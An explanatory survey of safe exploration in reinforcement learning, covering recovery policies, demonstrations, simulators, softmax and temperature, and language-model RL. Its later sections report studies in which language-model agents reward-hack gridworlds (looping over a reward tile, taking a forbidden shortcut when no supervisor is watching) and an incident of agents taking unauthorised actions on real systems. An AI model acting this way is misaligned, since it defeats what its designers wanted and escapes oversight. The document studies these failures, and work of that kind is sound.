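The agent plans in its learned model, where it can make dangerous mistakes without harm. Each simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. The agent therefore looks for routes that earn more than the cautious policy without triggering it. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, so exploration doesn't depend on random actions.

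Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. It stayed within the safety budget throughout training on all five, and it matched or beat every other method that also stayed within the budget. They then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car kept to the safety limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. Nobody had to label the car's actions, but the designers needed a simulator good enough to produce a safe starting policy.

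A recovery policy is less useful if the danger estimate is wrong. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a recovery policy on a simulated quadcopter, with a danger estimate trained only on recorded data. The method had a 50% error rate even though the predicted risk stayed low. The paper says the likely reason is that the recovery policy took the aircraft into situations unlike those in the data. The original method also improves its estimate through further experience, but this test omitted that step.

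The recovery itself can fail too. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot called Ant recovered from 91.3% of the situations that triggered its recovery policy. Without a rule that favours states where recovery works, it recovered from only 70.4%. The rule made almost no difference for two other robots with reliable recovery policies. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

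Adding a recovery policy after training can also hurt performance. *CRRL* (2026) attached a recovery module to a driving policy that had trained without one, and several measures of its driving got worse. According to the paper, the policy had never experienced an intervention and couldn't adapt when the module took control. An agent should therefore train with the same safety system it will have when deployed.

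### Demonstrations and advice

Demonstrations let an agent start with a reasonable policy instead of a random one. García and Fernández give the example of the 2009 reinforcement learning competition, where the winning entry in the helicopter task started from copies of error-free teacher policies and allowed only slight changes to them.

Demonstrations protect the agent only in the states they cover. Suppose a teacher shows the agent the middle route on the cliff grid, and the agent's other estimates start at zero. The first time a random move takes the agent down to the edge, it enters a cell the teacher never visited, where all four moves have an estimate of zero. If it breaks ties at random, it is as likely to choose "down" as any other move. Saunders and colleagues add that further training can introduce catastrophic behaviour into a policy that was safe at first.

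An agent can also ask for advice when it is unsure, but it needs a good rule for when to ask. Under Clouse's 1997 rule, the agent asks for help when all the actions have similar values. García and Fernández note that this works badly in mazes, where the true values are always similar. On the cliff grid, the correct values without exploration differ by only two points in most of the middle row, but by 102 in the first edge cell. Once the agent had learned these values, it would ask for help where mistakes do little harm and act alone beside the cliff.

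In García and Fernández's method, the agent asks for advice when its current state is too far from any it already knows. They found that a fixed distance threshold could trigger the request too late, so in a later version the agent is more likely to ask as the distance grows.

### Training in a simulator first

Training in a simulator makes disasters harmless, as in the island navigation grid. The danger then comes from differences between the simulator and the real environment.

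Suppose the real cliff has crumbled, so that the ten cells of the edge row are now cliff too. A Q-learning agent trained in a simulator of the old grid walks off the cliff, even at ε = 0. A Sarsa agent that learned the middle route at ε = 0.1 now walks along the new edge, but it crosses safely if it no longer explores. Exploring during training has given the Sarsa agent some protection against an error in the simulator.

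Saunders and colleagues also point out that accurately simulating people is infeasible for many tasks, and that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. A simulator is therefore probably more useful for learning to steer a race car around tyres than for learning to drive among pedestrians.

### Guarantees during training

Some of these methods come with proofs about what happens while the agent is still learning.

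| Source | What holds during training | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | The agent never breaks the safety rule | The model covers everything the environment can do, and the shield stays on |
| Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with high probability | A safe starting policy, smooth dynamics with known limits, reliable uncertainty estimates |
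| Plaut and colleagues | The chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the run gets longer | A mentor is always available, and its actions in similar situations are a good guide |

SOOPER's guarantee limits the average cost, so it can allow accidents. If each fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, the agent may fall about once every 20 episodes, ignoring discounting. An agent that can break permanently would need two extensions that Wendl and colleagues list as future work: limits on the probability of entering particular states, and learning without resets between episodes.

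Plaut and colleagues showed, without relying on resets, that an agent can gradually stop asking for help if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. In 2025 they extended this result to environments where actions permanently affect later states, showing that the agent can earn high reward while asking for help less and less often.

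The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. In the cliff grid, the mentor moves down from the cell above the goal, but the same move from one cell to the left goes over the cliff. So distance on the grid is a poor measure of similarity here, and a description of each cell that included what lies below it would work better.

Claims of "zero violation" can also have exceptions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "Zero Constraint Violation" in its subtitle, but one guarantee in its analysis allows limited violations during an initial estimation phase and rules them out only afterwards. An irreversible disaster could happen during that phase.

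*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a safety guarantee that applies from the first step. Each update uses at most half of a cautious estimate of the remaining safety margin, so the policy approaches the limit without crossing it. Under the theorem's conditions on the constraints and step sizes, the probability that all the policies the agent tries are safe is at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ is the allowed error probability per update. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ can be at most 0.00005, and a run ten times as long needs a δ one-tenth that size.

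## Other ways to explore, from softmax to language models

Besides adding outside knowledge through a shield or a supervisor, a designer can replace the rule that produces the random actions. Epsilon-greedy gives every action a probability of at least ε/k, however often that action has led to disaster. Other rules can be compared by the probability they give to an action the agent already knows is disastrous.

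### Softmax

Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability that depends on its estimated value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), summed over all actions b

The *temperature* τ sets how strongly the values affect the agent's choice. At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the best action, and at a very high one it picks almost uniformly. The table shows both rules applied to the first edge cell of the cliff grid, where the correct values without exploration are −11, −13, −13 and −113.

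| Rule | "Right" | "Up" and "left", each | "Down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 92.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 78.7% | 10.7% | practically zero |
| Softmax, τ = 10 | 37.9% | 31.0% | 0.0014% |
| Softmax, τ = 100 | 30.1% | 29.5% | 10.9% |

At τ = 1, the softmax agent tries the two harmless alternatives much more often than the epsilon-greedy agent, and it almost never falls. At τ = 10, it falls about once in 71,000 visits, but it also wanders, because a difference of two points hardly affects its choice.

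The temperature's effect depends on the size of the rewards. If the designer divided every reward by 100 and left τ at 1, the agent would step off the cliff on 10.9% of its visits, as in the last row. Epsilon-greedy doesn't have this problem because it depends only on which action ranks first.

Softmax offers no protection before the agent has learned anything. When all four estimates are zero, the agent has a 25% chance of choosing "down", as does an epsilon-greedy agent that breaks ties at random. At a step size of 0.1, the first fall lowers the estimate for "down" to about −10. If the other estimates are still near zero, softmax at τ = 10 then chooses "down" 10.9% of the time, while epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1 chooses it 2.5% of the time. The softmax agent needs three falls from that cell to get below 2.5%, and after ten falls the chance is about 0.05%.

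The protection also disappears if the agent forgets. Suppose a neural network's estimate for "down" drifts from −113 back up to −15. Epsilon-greedy still chooses "down" only 2.5% of the time, because "right" still ranks first, but softmax at τ = 10 chooses it 20% of the time.

Changing the rule also changes what an on-policy learner learns about the edge. At ε = 0.1, the chance of stepping off lowers the value that Expected Sarsa backs up from the first edge cell by about 2.6 points. With softmax at τ = 10, the reduction is about 0.001 points. The falls no longer give the agent a reason to take the detour, so it may learn to walk beside the cliff, where a later error in its estimates would do the most harm.

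In games like friend or foe, where the agent has to be unpredictable, softmax works better than repeating one favourite action with occasional random moves, because it spreads its choices among actions of similar value. *CoupVisor* (2026), a paper on decisions in a bluffing game, likewise argues that strong play requires randomly mixing truthful moves, bluffs and challenges.

### Repeating a random action

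Epsilon-greedy draws a new random action each time it explores, so the agent rarely gets far from its usual route. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) proposed that the agent also draw a random number of steps and repeat the action for that long. The probability of a run of n steps is proportional to 1/n², so about 61% of runs last one step, 13% last at least five and 6% last at least ten.

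With ordinary epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1, the chance of five exploratory moves in a row in a given direction is about one in 100 million. If the agent repeats each exploratory action for several steps, the chance that it starts such a run on a given step is about one in 300, so it can find a reward on the far side of a room much sooner.

Dabney and colleagues tested the method on four small problems with rare rewards, including a 23 × 23 grid with one reward diagonally across from the start. It improved performance on all four. When they added it to R2D2 and trained on 57 Atari games, the median score rose from 16.4 to 17.8 times human level. A more elaborate method, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, helped on some games that are hard to explore but lowered the median to 11.1.

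On the cliff grid, the same change removes most of the benefit of keeping a distance from the edge, because an agent in the middle row can now fall after one slip that lasts two steps, where before it took two separate slips.

| Agent's row | Chance of a fall per cell, single random moves | With repeated moves |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| Middle | 1 in 1,600 | about 1 in 100 |
| Top | 1 in 64,000 | about 1 in 160 |

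These figures assume ε = 0.1 and an agent that climbs back after a slip. The first spare row cuts the risk by a factor of 2.5 instead of 40, and over ten cells the middle row has about a 10% chance of a fall. The second spare row now avoids about four points of losses but takes two extra steps, so the top row becomes the better route. With single random moves, the middle row was slightly better. The agent needs more room to be equally safe, and a designer who reuses an ε from an earlier project will get more accidents than the step-by-step formula predicts.

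Dabney and colleagues expected this kind of trouble. They write that their method should do significantly worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy in grids with many "mines" that end the episode and in mazes with frequent turns. Long runs can also waste time, since an agent might walk into the same wall for thousands of steps.

### Noise in actions, rewards and weights

With Gaussian noise on continuous actions, the risk depends on how close the chosen action is to a dangerous one. Suppose a robot drives off a ledge if noise pushes its steering command more than 0.4 to the right of the one it chose. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that happens on 2.3% of steps, close to the 2.5% on the cliff edge at ε = 0.1. With a margin of 0.8, it happens on 0.003%. Learning that the ledge is deadly reduces the risk only if the robot learns to aim farther from it.

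An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. *Entropy* measures the spread:

H = −Σ π(a|s) × log π(a|s)

A policy's entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The designer multiplies the entropy by a coefficient and adds it to the objective. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes this total is exactly softmax, with the coefficient as the temperature. An action known to be disastrous therefore gets a tiny probability if the coefficient is small compared with the penalty.

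A noisy network adds random numbers to its weights, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimated value. The agent steps off the cliff only if the noise outweighs the 102-point gap between "right" and "down". If the noise shifted each estimate independently with a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance of this would be below 0.02%. But if the network draws new noise only once per episode, a bad draw can mislead the agent in every cell along the edge, as policy churn can.

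### How language models explore

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The most basic form of exploration is to sample each token from the model's probabilities, which are computed by applying the softmax formula to the network's raw scores instead of action values.

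Before reinforcement learning begins, those scores mostly reflect which continuations are likely in the text the model has learned from, and they are not estimates of reward. A harmful action therefore starts with whatever probability the model gives it as a continuation, and training lowers that probability only if the model tries the action and receives a low reward. Designers usually train with methods such as GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and makes the better-than-average ones more likely.

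Choosing tokens uniformly at random would be an almost useless way for a language model to explore. The model in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. At ε = 0.1, a 1,000-token response would contain about 100 tokens drawn at random from that vocabulary, and nearly all of them would be nonsense in context. Even at ε = 0.001, most responses of that length would contain at least one random token.

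Many training set-ups exclude unlikely tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports training at a temperature of 1.0 with eight responses per prompt, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The excluded tokens cannot be sampled, whereas epsilon-greedy gives every action a minimum probability. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) widens the choice during training. The model samples from its ten most likely tokens until it has produced 50 million tokens, from the top twenty until 100 million, and from the full vocabulary after that. Most epsilon schedules instead reduce exploration as training goes on.

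Excluding unlikely tokens does not by itself prevent a language model from producing a dangerous command, because the model may assign that command's tokens a high probability.

### Temperature and the loss of variety

The temperature has the largest effect on rare choices. If the model has two options and gives one of them 1% at a temperature of 1.0, that option gets 2.1% at 1.2 and only 0.05% at 0.6. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let it Calm*, compared these three temperatures with a schedule that cools down within each response. It starts at 1.2 and uses this formula for the tth token:

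τ_t = the larger of 1 + 1.2 − e^(t/d) and τ_min

The idea is that the first tokens decide the direction of an answer, while later randomness mostly spoils the details. The designer sets d, which controls how fast the temperature falls. With d at its starting value of 25, the temperature reaches a floor of 0.1 by the 19th token. Because d grows by 5 with each training step, after 100 steps the temperature takes about 390 tokens to reach that floor.

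On mathematics problems, models trained with this schedule were more likely than models trained at a fixed temperature to get at least one of 16 answers right. The advantage shrank during training. The larger model, with 7 billion weights, also needed a minimum temperature of 0.8, because lower temperatures could make it produce plausible but wrong solutions.

During training, a model tends to repeat what has earned rewards, so its entropy falls and it tries fewer alternatives. Researchers call this *entropy collapse*. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows entropy falling to a low level for the standard methods it tested. It also reports results for its own method at different training temperatures. At 0.01, the model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when it had several. At 4, the model stayed random throughout training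 and performed worse.

A model can lose access to good solutions in this way. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that a model may not sample correct but improbable solutions even in many attempts. A solution with a probability of one in a million appears in about one of every 125,000 groups of eight responses. Improbable harmful actions become rare for the same reason. But if training has settled on a harmful behaviour, less variety makes the model repeat it more reliably.

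Instead of using a fixed temperature, the model in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) learns to set the temperature for each token based on its internal state and the rewards it receives.

### Mixing in deliberate exploration

A few methods for language models resemble epsilon-greedy more closely, but they usually mix in something more sensible than uniform random tokens.

In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), an agent doing household tasks in a text game explores for a whole attempt at a time. It is rewarded for exploring in one of every six attempts and for completing the task in the other five. An agent trained only on the task gained almost nothing from a later exploration phase, and one trained only on exploration was much worse at the task. In *REX-RAG* (2025), the model makes extra attempts with a prompt that suggests a different line of reasoning, and it makes more of them when a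 larger share of its answers are wrong. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixes the model's probabilities for the next token with those of an expert model.

Random draws make more sense when the designer applies them to a short list of complete actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model a bandit problem with ten buttons and 50 presses. The smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%, with hardly any new buttons tried after the first ten presses. When the models did not write out their reasoning first, they tried only 25%. Adding an ε of 0.1 would give each untried button a 33% chance of being pressed during the remaining 40 presses, so a larger model would discover about one more of the three or four it had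 missed.

Schmied and colleagues tested epsilon-greedy among other exploration methods for fine-tuning. Their set-up also contains an accidental version of it. If the model's output doesn't contain a valid action, the program carries out a random one and subtracts 5 from the reward, so the rate of random actions depends on how often the model makes a formatting mistake. This is harmless in a game, but an agent that controls real equipment should do nothing when its output doesn't contain a valid action.

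### Language models in the safety gridworlds

Two studies from 2026 put language models into text versions of the safety gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built in 2017. Some of these grids have a visible reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, first tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B without training them on the grids. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the dangers. All four models nearly solved island navigation, because they had already learned enough about maps in earlier training to avoid the water. The 2017 agents had entered it more than 100 times while learning. The language models did much worse on the lava grid with the moved bridge, with average returns between −6.5 and −54.7.

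Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on four of the grids. In *absent supervisor*, a shortcut crosses a forbidden cell. The hidden score always includes a penalty for this, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. The untrained models scored poorly on both measures. After training, the 14-billion model reached about 40 on the visible reward but only about 25 on the hidden score, and the smaller models had even lower hidden scores.

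In *boat race*, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile instead of completing laps. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, out of a possible 50 or so.

The smaller models also failed at island navigation after training, because they mistook the water for the goal. Both end the episode, and entering the water early loses fewer points than a long search, so training reinforced the mistake. The same would happen on a cliff if a fall ended the episode with too small a penalty. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal, but the others did not reach it reliably.

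Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix these failures with more exploration:

- A prompt told the model to consider unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut in absent supervisor, it settled on the same unsafe route.
- A longer record of its own moves, ten steps instead of two, made no difference.
- An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in place. At 0.1, the model produced incoherent text and training broke down.

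They conclude that varying individual tokens is a poor way to get the model to commit to a different route. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning in their survey, noting that many differently worded answers can follow the same strategy. Dabney and colleagues address this problem on a grid by repeating actions, but repeating a token would not have the same effect in a text.

Insufficient exploration explains boat race well, because completing laps would also have earned more visible reward. It explains absent supervisor less well. In another version of that grid, when nobody is watching, the shortcut earns 47 visible points and the safe route earns 41. A model that tried both routes a thousand times would still prefer the shortcut in those episodes, because the reward it learns from doesn't include the penalty.

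### Adding a danger signal

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes that other version, in which the model receives the missing information. The model's weights stay fixed. It plans a complete sequence of moves, makes several attempts, and receives a one-bit warning for each dangerous step, with no explanation. It then writes a set of rules for itself to use in the next round.

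The table shows median hidden scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after three rounds of three attempts, with three random seeds. In the "reward only" version, the model also wrote rules for itself but saw no warnings. In the last version, the model had a fixed instruction and wrote no rules.

| Grid | Danger warnings | Reward only | Fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off switch | 42 | 38 | 38 |
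| Absent supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and gold | 44 | 44 | −4 |

With warnings, the model usually found safe behaviour within one or two rounds. Reflecting on reward alone was harmful in boat race, where the model started with a safe route and then switched to exploiting the reward after reflecting. Gallego concludes that reflection on reward alone degrades safety, but it did not do so on every grid. In whisky and gold, reflecting on reward alone worked as well as the warnings, because losing control of its moves also reduced the agent's visible reward. With Gemini 3 Flash, it also matched the warnings in absent supervisor.

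The whisky result also depends heavily on how the grid is described. Çağatan and Zhao's models nearly solved it without training, while Gallego's models kept taking the whisky when they had only a fixed instruction. Gallego described the whisky as an "item" worth 5 points, which probably made the models more likely to take it than if it had been an unexplained letter on a map.

Gallego also tested false alarms. When half of all safe steps produced a warning, the average hidden score dropped by only 15%, but it dropped by 59% in the absent supervisor environment. In the boat race environment, the score was lowest when just 5% of safe steps produced false warnings, perhaps because the model treated each one as real. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which would be more dangerous in practice.

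These warnings arrive only after the agent has taken the dangerous action, whereas a shield intervenes beforehand. The method therefore suits recoverable mistakes. Someone still has to build a monitor that detects danger.

### Unauthorised actions and randomness

In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that some language-model agents had taken unauthorised actions on real systems during testing that year. Such actions are not evidence about epsilon-greedy exploration.

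A fall at ε = 0.1 is a single move that the agent rates as its worst option, and the agent goes back to its route afterward if it can. Breaking into a computer system takes many steps, and the agent has to read the result of one command before it can choose the next. Uniform random tokens would not produce even the first command, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 and ε = 0.1, the chance of randomly drawing a particular sequence of five tokens is less than one in 10^30.

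Sampling may still affect how often such actions occur, since it determines which of several plausible plans the agent starts on. A developer can check this by running the same situation many times at different temperatures. If the agent takes the unauthorised action in 1% of runs, a batch of 16 runs has a 15% chance of including at least one, by the same arithmetic as repeated steps beside a cliff. Lowering the temperature would help if the model assigns the action a low probability. But if the action is part of the model's most probable plan, a lower temperature will make it more frequent, and the developer has to change the reward, the training or the agent's permissions.
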